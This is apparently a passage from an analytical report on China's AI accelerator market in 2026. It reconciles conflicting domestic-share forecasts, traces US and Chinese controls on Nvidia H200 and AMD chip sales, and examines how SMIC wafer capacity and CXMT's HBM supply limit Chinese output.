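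By IDC's count, domestic chips made up 27% of GPUs and 64% of all accelerators shipped in the same six months. The GPU share is still well above the forecast of 9.6%, and a difference in units may explain some of the gap. 金证研 also puts GPUs at 89% of China's AI chip market, while IDC has them at just under half of shipments. The article evidently combines figures for different markets or years.

#### Official sales or everything that arrives

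Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to its customer, often a server maker outside China. The finished server may reach a Chinese data centre months later. An analyst who counts new sales will leave those chips out of the later period, while one who counts arriving servers will include them. The difference is normally small but becomes large when a government suddenly stops sales and companies continue to install the chips they already have.

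Unofficial imports are a bigger problem. Chips that reach China through intermediaries don't appear as Chinese sales in Nvidia's accounts, but they do the same work as chips bought openly. In a market with 90 domestic chips and 10 official foreign ones, another 30 unofficial chips would reduce the domestic share from 90% to 69%. An analyst can reasonably exclude them from a forecast of what suppliers will sell, but an estimate of how much China still depends on Nvidia has to include them.

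#### Where the chip comes from

Analysts usually count chips as Chinese based on who designed them. Counting by where they are made would give a lower share. In a market of 100 chips, if 90 were Chinese-designed but 20 of those had processors from a foreign foundry, the domestic share would be 90% by design and 70% by manufacture. None of the published market shares is adjusted for this difference.

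During a shortage, self-sufficiency rates are lower than market shares. Morgan Stanley put China's rate at 35% for 2025 and 45% for 2026 in an October report, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026). Morgan Stanley's 45% and TrendForce's nearly 90% could both be correct if buyers receive only about half of the chips they want.

### One set of shipments, several shares

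The unit used to measure market share can change the result as much as the choice of which chips to count. Suppose China receives 90 Ascend 910B chips from Huawei and 10 H200s from Nvidia. A Chinese brokerage note, *摩尔线程、沐曦股份 IPO 首发成功* (2025), lists the 910B at 256 teraflops (trillion calculations per second) at 16-bit precision and the H200 at 1,979. By those figures, Huawei would supply 90% of the chips but a smaller share of the computing power.

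The H200 figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips half the multiplications. Few models use it, and without it the H200 reaches about 990 teraflops. The example also assumes that an H200 costs three times as much as a 910B.

| Unit | 90 Chinese chips | 10 Nvidia chips | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Money (910B = 1, H200 = 3) | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| Computing power, without sparsity | 23,040 teraflops | 9,900 teraflops | 70% |
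| Computing power, with sparsity for the H200 | 23,040 teraflops | 19,790 teraflops | 54% |

The same shipments thus give a domestic share anywhere from 54% to 90%. The domestic share of spending depends on the price assumed for the H200. It would be 82% if an H200 cost twice as much as a 910B, and 64% if it cost five times as much. The figures for computing power measure only peak arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to how well many chips work together.

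The effect is stronger where the foreign share is larger. In IDC's count for the first half of 2026, 64% of accelerators were Chinese. If every foreign chip had been an H200 and every Chinese one a 910B, Chinese companies would have supplied only 31% of the computing power. The true figure is probably higher, because newer Chinese chips are faster than the 910B and some of the Nvidia chips may have been much weaker than the H200. Still, the count doesn't establish that Chinese companies supplied most of the computing power, and Radar Digital rightly points out that IDC measured neither computing capacity nor revenue.

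Measuring market share by revenue instead of units can also favour domestic suppliers. If foreign companies can sell only weakened chips or cheap graphics cards, their share of revenue may be lower than their share of units. Nvidia's 2025 market shares in IDC's and Bernstein's figures fit that pattern.

### Why the 90% doesn't fit IDC's count

According to IDC, China received about 2 million accelerators in the first half of 2026, of which Nvidia shipped 678,000. For the forecast to hold this year, foreign chips could make up no more than 10% of the total, so the total would have to be at least 6.78 million. Even if no more foreign chips arrived, Chinese companies would have to supply nearly 4.8 million in the second half.

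Those assumptions favour the forecast because they ignore AMD and other foreign suppliers. If foreign companies together had 36% of the first half's shipments, they delivered about 720,000 chips, and the year's total would have to be 7.2 million for the domestic share to reach 90%. TrendForce wrote "nearly 90%", so the share could be slightly lower. With a domestic share of 88% and no foreign chips except Nvidia's, the year's total would have to be 5.65 million, and more than 3.6 million of those chips would still have to ship in the second half.

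Chinese companies could hardly expand that quickly. On IDC's count, they shipped about 1.28 million chips in the first half and would need to ship almost four times as many, or about 4.8 million, in the second half to meet TrendForce's forecast. According to Southern Metropolis Daily, Morgan Stanley expects them to ship 4.8 million AI chips in the whole of 2027, when it also expects a jump in advanced chip production and in Chinese HBM.

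IDC's own forecast for the year leaves only 2.8 million chips of all kinds for the second half and implies that foreign chips will continue to arrive. Radar Digital reports that IDC expects GPU shipments to fall by 9% this year. China received roughly 2.6 million GPUs in 2025 (the total of 4 million chips minus the non-GPU accelerators), so a 9% drop means about 2.4 million in 2026. With 991,000 delivered by June, IDC must expect about 1.4 million more by December. Even if Chinese companies doubled their GPU shipments to 540,000 in the second half, well over 800,000 of those GPUs would be foreign. Foreign chips would then make up about a third of all chips shipped in the full year.

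The 90% forecast can therefore hold only on a narrower count than IDC's. DigiTimes's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators for data centres in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of the Chinese cards that IDC counted, which suggests how much narrower the count behind the 90% forecast may be.

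If TrendForce uses a similar definition, and if those 2.123 million chips are 90% of the high-end market, the market is about 2.36 million chips and the foreign part about 236,000. Nvidia had already shipped 678,000 chips by June, according to IDC, almost three times that number. TrendForce's count would have to exclude at least 440,000 of them, or nearly two-thirds, as well as every foreign chip shipped in the second half of the year. This estimate is only approximate because it combines two firms' definitions, but reconciling the figures would require leaving out most of the Nvidia chips as well as some mid-range Chinese cards.

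### Which Nvidia chips did IDC count?

凤凰网 reports that IDC's Nvidia total could even include the B200 and B300, chips from Nvidia's advanced Blackwell generation, because IDC didn't name the products. Nvidia's accounts can rule out only one of the explanations as the main one.

Official sales of the H200 can explain only a small part of the difference. Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecasts for each of the three quarters from February to October 2026. It did deliver some H200s, but they brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue.

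Nvidia's quarterly revenue figures show data-centre revenue of $75.2 billion and $89.0 billion for the two quarters between late January and late July 2026, so that 1% limit comes to about $1.6 billion. Spread over 678,000 chips, this would be about $2,400 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $1.6 billion would buy only about 55,000.

Older stock fits Nvidia's accounts better. Server makers could have bought H20s in 2025 and delivered them in 2026, and Nvidia would then have recorded the revenue in 2025. Some of this probably happened, but 678,000 chips is a very large stock, about two-thirds of all the Nvidia chips that IDC counted in the second half of 2025. Accelerators were scarce in China, so companies had little reason to leave that many unused unless they were waiting for Beijing's position on the H20 to become clear. No published inventory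 figure confirms or rules out a stock of that size.

IDC's number may also include graphics cards, which TrendForce's high-end category probably leaves out. Nvidia's outlook excludes only data-centre computing, so the company could sell workstation cards in China without contradicting it. Its only other line of business, Edge Computing, presumably includes such cards and earned $13.6 billion worldwide in the same two quarters. If all 678,000 chips were cards sold at $5,000 each, they would account for $3.4 billion, or a quarter of that. Graphics cards could easily explain part of IDC's number but are unlikely to explain it all.

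Unofficial imports could also be large enough to explain the difference. Southern Metropolis Daily reports that Blackwell chips can't enter China through legal channels, so any B200s or B300s in IDC's count came by other routes. SemiAnalysis's estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips would equal about 750,000 chips if each needed two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. This comparison is rough, because the estimate may cover a longer period than the first half of 2026 and the power per chip is an assumption.

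Nvidia's revenue by country doesn't show how many of its chips reach China, because the company reports revenue by billing location. Fortune (2025) reports that revenue billed to Singapore rose 80% to $10.1 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2025. Nvidia said these products were "almost always shipped elsewhere" and attributed 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue billed there to customers based in the United States. Large sales through Singapore are therefore not in themselves evidence of smuggling, and many chips could still reach China even if little revenue is billed there.

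IDC's estimate may also be too high. Huawei has admitted that Nvidia's sales in China are hard to count, and outside analysts have to infer them from server makers, distributors and buyers. But an error large enough to make TrendForce's forecast correct would be extraordinary. If IDC's Chinese numbers are unchanged, Nvidia and its foreign rivals would have to have delivered only about 140,000 chips in total, a fifth of IDC's figure, for foreign chips to make up 10% of the first half's shipments.

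A mixture of graphics cards, older stock and unofficial imports seems the most likely explanation for the difference, but the share of each is a guess. If the chips missing from TrendForce's count are mostly graphics cards, Chinese suppliers may supply close to 90% of the high-end market. If they are mostly smuggled Blackwell chips, the 90% figure covers only open sales and leaves out some of the most powerful accelerators in China.

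## Whether Nvidia and AMD will be able to sell in China

An American company needs permission from two governments before it can deliver an advanced AI chip to a customer in mainland China. For Nvidia's H200, a sale goes through these steps:

1. A Chinese company orders the chips, and Nvidia asks the US Commerce Department for a licence to sell to that company.
2. Nvidia brings the chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff, and then sends them on.
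3. China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, approves or refuses the purchase.
4. Chinese customs officers let the chips into the mainland.

Until December 2025, the US government used export licensing to stop most sales of chips this powerful. Since then, the Chinese government has held up most imports of these chips, and Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026.

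### The early controls and the H20

The US government first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia responded with slower versions that stayed under the limits. In October 2023 the government tightened the rules to cover those versions too. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia expected its sales to the affected countries to fall sharply and was already working on new chips that wouldn't trigger the restrictions. One of these was the H20.

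In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess H20 stock and purchase commitments, according to a summary of its accounts on the website Game Industry Library. By July the administration had changed its mind, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast for the next quarter. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company could still ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if geopolitical issues eased, according to a transcript on the financial site AlphaStreet. By November 2025, Nvidia had earned about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, though Bernstein had added $10.5 billion of H20 sales to its estimate for the year.

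By then, the main obstacle was the Chinese government. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20 had hidden security flaws, which Nvidia denied. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

The $50 million also makes old stock a less likely explanation for a count as large as IDC's 678,000 Nvidia chips in the first half of 2026. If server makers were still delivering H20s to China then, they must have bought nearly all of them before April 2025 and held them for most of a year or longer.

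### Washington's approval of the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The decision followed a summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. By then Beijing had switched to encouraging the use of domestic chips, ABC News reports.

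The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, the one before Blackwell. TrendForce expected Washington to follow an "N-1" or "N-2" strategy, letting China buy chips one or two generations behind the newest. The permitted chip would then improve every few years, and Nvidia could keep a place in the Chinese market as long as domestic chips lagged behind the permitted one.

The Commerce Department put the decision into a rule in January 2026. The department had generally refused applications to export such chips, but now it would review each one individually, subject to conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and the exporter has to show that American customers aren't facing shortages. Sales of a product to China also can't exceed half of its sales in the United States. The government takes its 25% as a tariff on chips entering the country, so an H200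 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States on its way to China. The government probably uses a tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Washington then granted licences fairly readily. By May it had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other companies received approval to buy Nvidia and AMD chips, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the US export-control bureau, had pressed his staff to speed up the H200 approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Each licensed company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips, so ten could have bought up to 1 million.

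### What happened to the H200 orders

Hardly any H200s reached China in the first half of 2026. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports". Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Kessler was referring to Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

Beijing relaxed its position slightly that month. Officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to use mainly Chinese chips for inference. Total approvals might stay below 200,000. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and was still focused on self-sufficiency.

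ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which relays a Financial Times report. Regulators wanted most of each company's licensed chips to stay off the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It had forecast no data-centre computing revenue from the country, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). The sales were only about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue that quarter, and equal to about 80,000 H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 per chip. The first deliveries, in the previous quarter, brought in less than $0.9 billion, so at that price Nvidia's licensed sales to China can't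 have been much above 110,000 chips in total.

Far more H200s than that were waiting in Hong Kong, about 600,000 by early November, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, more than five times the licensed sales Nvidia has reported. So most of them probably still belonged to Nvidia or to business partners whose purchases it doesn't record as sales to China. Tom's Hardware had reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers. The Reuters number could also be too high, since it comes from two unnamed people.

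On 17 November Kress told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She had become interim chief executive the week before, when Huang resigned. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia again left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. This is much weaker evidence than Kress's statement, because the previous forecast had also assumed no such revenue and $2.4 billion followed.

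Kress didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. The stock in Hong Kong is enough to explain it, since Nvidia gains little by sending more chips to a port where hundreds of thousands are already stuck. Politics may also have contributed. On the same day, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

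Whether Nvidia could sell in China in 2027 depends partly on why it stopped. If the reason was unsold stock, it could start again soon after Beijing let the chips in, but Chinese approval wouldn't be enough if the board wants to leave the trade. The US could also block sales. As of 3 December, Congress was weighing stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

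### How Beijing limits foreign chips

Beijing has published very little about its restrictions on foreign AI chips. Officials give most instructions directly to companies, and outsiders learn of them from the press. This makes the policy hard to verify and easy to change, as the small opening for the H200 in the summer of 2026 showed.

Import approval is the Chinese government's most powerful tool for restricting US chip sales. The NDRC decides on each H200 purchase separately, so if a company's US licence covers 100,000 chips, the NDRC can allow 10,000 in for training and keep the other 90,000 out of the mainland. Chinese buyers can't lawfully get around this, even if they prefer Nvidia.

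Guidance to internet companies is less formal. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a graphics card Nvidia made for China. Large internet companies need the regulator's goodwill in many other matters, so they have good reason to comply even without a written ban.

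The government is stricter about foreign chips in projects it funds. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. A month later, the Financial Times reported that the industry ministry had for the first time added domestic AI chips, including Huawei's and Cambricon's, to its list of approved suppliers. Government bodies and state-owned companies use this list when they buy technology. The list only indirectly affects private internet companies, which buy the most accelerators.

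The largest measure is the five-year data-centre plan that Gao described, which requires at least 80% of the technology to be domestic. Its budget is roughly $295 billion, or about $59 billion a year, though that presumably also covers buildings, power and networks.

The 80% minimum wouldn't by itself produce the 90% share that TrendForce forecasts. Suppose that data centres under the plan buy 40% of China's accelerators. If exactly 80% of their chips are domestic, 97% of the chips that other buyers purchase would have to be domestic for the national share to reach 90%. Even if the data centres under the plan use only domestic chips, the other buyers would need 83%. Private companies are unlikely to buy that many domestic chips voluntarily, so whether the share reaches 90% depends more on import approvals than on the plan.

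### AMD and the weaker Nvidia cards

AMD needs the same two permissions as Nvidia and has a much smaller business in China. The US government restricted AMD's China chip, the MI308, in April 2025 along with Nvidia's H20, and later allowed its sale on the same 15% terms. AMD then reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China for the last quarter of 2025 and forecast about $100 million for the next quarter. The approvals of July 2026 suggest that Washington is still willing to let AMD sell, but there is no sign that Beijing treats AMD's chips more favorably than Nvidia's.

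Bernstein's forecast that AMD will take about 12% of the market in 2026 therefore looks too high. Bernstein's other figures imply a market of about $24 billion, so 12% would be $2.9 billion, or more than $700 million a quarter. At $100 million a quarter, AMD would have less than 2%. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with TrendForce's, which leaves only 10% for all foreign suppliers combined, though Bernstein's share measures revenue and TrendForce's probably measures chips.

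Chinese companies have turned to a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the US limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). That is nearly twice the $19 billion that Bernstein expects all Chinese chip companies to sell this year.

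The orders suggest that Chinese buyers still want foreign chips, but they probably overstate real demand, because customers who expect to receive only a fraction of an order have a reason to ask for too much. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) gives a lower, shorter-term figure of tens of thousands of cards by early 2027, about 1% of orders that had by then grown to 6 million. It attributes the shortfall to Nvidia's limited production capacity.

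These cards probably fall outside TrendForce's high-end category, but they could greatly change a broader count such as IDC's. IDC's forecasts imply that about two-thirds of this year's 4.8 million accelerators will be Chinese. An additional 3 million Nvidia cards would reduce the domestic share to about 41%, while an additional 60,000 would hardly change it.

### Foreign chips that the market figures miss

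Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in data centres abroad. Chips in Malaysia, for example, don't count as shipments to China even if a Chinese company uses them constantly. If China has 90 domestic chips and 10 foreign ones, and its companies rent another 25 Nvidia chips abroad, domestic chips make up 90% of the chips in the country but 72% of the chips its companies use.

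Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may also have bought Blackwell chips themselves through a possible loophole. The Commerce Department issued guidance on it on 31 May 2026. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, complained to Kessler in July that the guidance let the companies keep the chips. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves, according to AsiaOne.

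The US government has since restricted remote use. The new rules, which Technopolis News dates to 16 November, took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that they require a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The operators of these data centres, mostly outside the US and China, did not previously need US permission for this business.

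Some Chinese AI companies depend heavily on this access. The model developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule doesn't directly change the domestic share, because the rented chips were never counted in it. But it will probably increase demand inside China, where Chinese suppliers are already short of chips, which could make Beijing more willing to release H200s for training.

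#### Estimates of unofficial imports

Chips also enter China without US permission, and estimates of how many vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand entered in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 restriction. SemiAnalysis's estimate is the largest, equal to perhaps 750,000 chips, though it may cover several years.

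Judging by prices, the unofficial supply seems to fall far short of demand. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. That is roughly $110,000 for each chip and its share of the server. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. If large numbers of H200s were reaching the mainland unofficially, the price probably wouldn't have tripled while 600,000 of them sat in Hong Kong. But high prices don't show how many chips arrive, and they make the unofficial trade more profitable.

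Even the lower estimates of unofficial chips would affect whether Chinese chips reach 90% of the market. DigiTimes forecasts 2.123 million Chinese high-end chips, which would be 90% of the market if there were 236,000 foreign ones. Another 140,000 unofficial chips on top of those 236,000 would reduce the domestic share to 85%, and another 750,000 would reduce it to 68%.

### How many H200s would change the 90%

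If all 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong entered the mainland in one year, and no other foreign high-end chips did, the market would grow to 2.723 million chips. Based on the same DigiTimes figure, Chinese chips would make up 2.123 million of those, or 78%, rather than the forecast 90%.

The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of H200s. Its last column adds 186,000 other foreign chips, such as AMD's. With those chips and 50,000 H200s, the domestic share is exactly 90%.

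| H200s entering in a year | Where the number comes from | Domestic share, no other foreign chips | Domestic share, 186,000 other foreign chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | about 10,000 each for five companies | 98% | 90% |
| 200,000 | upper limit reported in July | 91% | 85% |
| 600,000 | stock in Hong Kong | 78% | 73% |
| 1 million | US licences for ten companies | 68% | 64% |

The top row is closest to what happened in 2026. Beijing let in tens of thousands of H200s, and Nvidia stopped shipping them with six weeks of the year left. TrendForce was therefore right in August to doubt that the H200 would arrive in large numbers, and the chip is now very unlikely to make this year's forecast wrong. With no H200s at all, the share in the last column would rise only from 90% to 92%.

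The main uncertainty for 2027 is the stock in Hong Kong, because Beijing could release it without any new shipment from Nvidia. Releasing it would have a smaller effect than in 2026 if Chinese production grows as expected. Morgan Stanley expects 4.8 million AI chips from Chinese companies that year, so 600,000 H200s would leave the domestic share at 89%, although Morgan Stanley's count may well include weaker chips than DigiTimes's. Foreign companies would probably need a steady supply of newer chips to regain a large share. Nvidia has asked Washington to approve Blackwell for China, but the November rule and the debate in Congress make approval less likely than it seemed a year ago.

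The H200's failure also casts doubt on IDC's forecast, which implies well over 800,000 foreign GPUs in the second half of 2026. Nvidia's licensed sales account for at most about 110,000 of these, and the RTX Pro 5500 for tens of thousands more. Unless other graphics cards and unofficial imports make up the difference, the foreign share for the year will be lower than the forecast implies. But IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in the first half, when almost no H200s were arriving, and whatever brought those chips into China may have continued.

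## Whether Chinese factories can make enough chips

Most of the H200s are stuck in Hong Kong, so China's supply of accelerators depends mainly on its own factories. Each high-end accelerator needs processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), HBM and advanced packaging. Chinese factories have some trouble with all three, but HBM is by far the scarcest. Huawei still raised its output in 2026, partly by using up foreign parts and partly by selling a chip with slower memory.

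### Processor dies without the newest machines

A foundry builds a circuit layer by layer, projecting a pattern onto the wafer with light and etching it into the surface. TSMC prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, and Epoch AI expects Chinese versions only after 2030. SMIC therefore uses deep ultraviolet light, whose wavelength of 193 nanometres is too long to print the finest lines side by side in one exposure.

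SMIC gets around this with multipatterning. It prints every second line, etches those lines, and then prints the ones in between. The densest layers may need three or four passes. Each pass takes machine time, so the same factory finishes fewer wafers. Each pass also has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. Suppose a chip has 20 fine layers and each pass succeeds 99.5% of the time. About 90% of the chips would work with one pass per layer, but only 74% with three.

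The method works, but only to a limited extent. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 found it was denser than before but significantly less efficient than foreign rivals. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%.

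Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three months for a similar process at TSMC. At that pace, Huawei has to start a chip around April to deliver it in December 2026, so production lines that opened in the second half of the year can hardly affect that year's market share.

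#### How many wafers SMIC has

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), estimates that SMIC could process about 45,000 advanced wafers (7-nanometre or better) a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The report calls these estimates conservative.

Many companies want these wafers. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) describe SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than chip design. Huawei also needs the same family of processes for its phones. Phone processors are small, so a larger share of them work, and Patel and colleagues wrote that making them had made better business sense for SMIC than making Ascend dies.

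Huawei is also building its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27% more than the year before, after spending almost nothing in 2022. Tom's Hardware reports that the new factories could exceed the current output of SMIC's comparable lines once they are fully running. This projection is much less certain than the estimates for SMIC because the factories still have to reach acceptable yields.

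#### Why large dies are expensive

Yield falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly at random, the yield, or fraction of dies that work, is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a 70% yield. This implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and at the same defect rate 12% of 800 mm² dies would work.

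The table applies that defect rate to Huawei's recent designs. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². The number of dies per 300 mm wafer comes from a standard formula that allows for incomplete dies at the edge.

| Processor design | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies | Processors per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
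| One 800 mm² die | 65 | 12% | 8 | 8 |
| Two 665 mm² dies (910C) | 80 | 18% | 14 | 7 |
| Two 400 mm² dies (950) | 143 | 35% | 50 | 25 |

With the smaller dies, Huawei gets about three and a half times as many processors from a wafer. Each 950 has about two-thirds of the 910C's computing power by Epoch AI's measure, so computing power per wafer slightly more than doubles. Actual yields are probably somewhat different, since the 70% figure is illustrative rather than measured. Designers can also increase the number of usable dies by switching off a few faulty cores and selling the rest of the die.

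### From wafers to finished accelerators

A worked example shows which part runs out first. It uses an accelerator like the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with HBM, and makes these assumptions:

- SMIC runs 60,000 advanced wafers a month and uses 20,000 of them for this accelerator.
- Each wafer holds 143 dies, of which 35% work.
- Each accelerator needs two dies and four HBM stacks.
- CXMT, China's largest memory maker, supplies 2 million HBM stacks a year, or 167,000 a month, and all of them go into this accelerator.
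- One package in five fails.

The 2 million stacks are the 2026 forecast of Patel and colleagues, and the packaging yield of 80% is the one Epoch AI uses.

| | Processor dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly supply | 1 million | 167,000 |
| Needed for each accelerator | 2 | 4 |
| Accelerators they could supply | 500,000 | 42,000 |
| Left after packaging failures | 400,000 | 33,000 |

The supply of HBM would limit the factories to 33,000 accelerators a month, or 400,000 a year, while there would be enough processor dies for 4.8 million a year. SMIC would need only about 1,700 wafers a month to match the HBM supply, less than 3% of its advanced capacity. Even if only one die in ten worked, the 20,000 wafers would provide enough dies for more than three times as many accelerators as the HBM could support.

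Patel and colleagues reached a similar result for the older 910C, which needs eight stacks of HBM. They estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000.

Huawei's behaviour also fits this. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), citing a story in The Information, reports that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM. It probably wouldn't do that unless it had processors waiting for memory.

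SMIC's capacity still matters. Many Chinese accelerators use memory other than HBM, and a shortage of wafers can limit their production. A small designer may also get no wafers even when Huawei has enough. The wafer estimates come from outside analysts, and if SMIC's usable capacity is much smaller than they think, 15 chip companies and the phone makers could use all of it. But for large accelerators with HBM, a moderate error in those estimates wouldn't close the gap between the supply of dies and the supply of memory.

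Packaging is a smaller problem. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and much of the equipment they need falls outside the export controls. Still, an accelerator with two processor dies and four memory stacks has six expensive parts, and one bad connection can ruin the whole package. If each part is attached correctly 97% of the time, 83% of the packages work. With 12 parts, 69% would work. Huawei plans to double the performance of each of its next two generations mainly by putting more silicon into each package, so packaging could become a more serious limit by 2028.

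### China's progress with HBM

HBM is hard to make because a manufacturer has to stack eight or more memory dies and connect them with thousands of tiny vertical wires. One bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each layer has a 95% chance of working, an eight-layer stack works 66% of the time and a 12-layer stack 54%.

CXMT already makes large amounts of ordinary computer memory and held 10% of the world market by revenue in the second quarter of 2026. At the end of August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory used in Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT had since sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned to begin limited production by the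 end of the year.

Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E meets specifications, two people told Reuters, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. At a 25% yield, CXMT has to process 2.8 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to get the same amount of usable memory. One of the two people said the chips performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, in tests and would cost more than foreign ones. CXMT is going ahead anyway, which shows how badly its customers need the chips.

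CXMT could begin mass production of HBM3E memory in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses these estimates in its model and assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so most of the 2026 increase would reach customers in 2027.

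CXMT's record results are weak evidence of its progress in HBM. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times as much as a year earlier. CXMT attributed the growth to more capacity, faster expansion at its factories and higher prices during a shortage of ordinary memory. Those prices may slow its move into HBM, because a wafer of ordinary memory now earns a great deal and most of an HBM3E wafer ends up as waste. But CXMT now has more money for new equipment.

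#### Huawei's own memory

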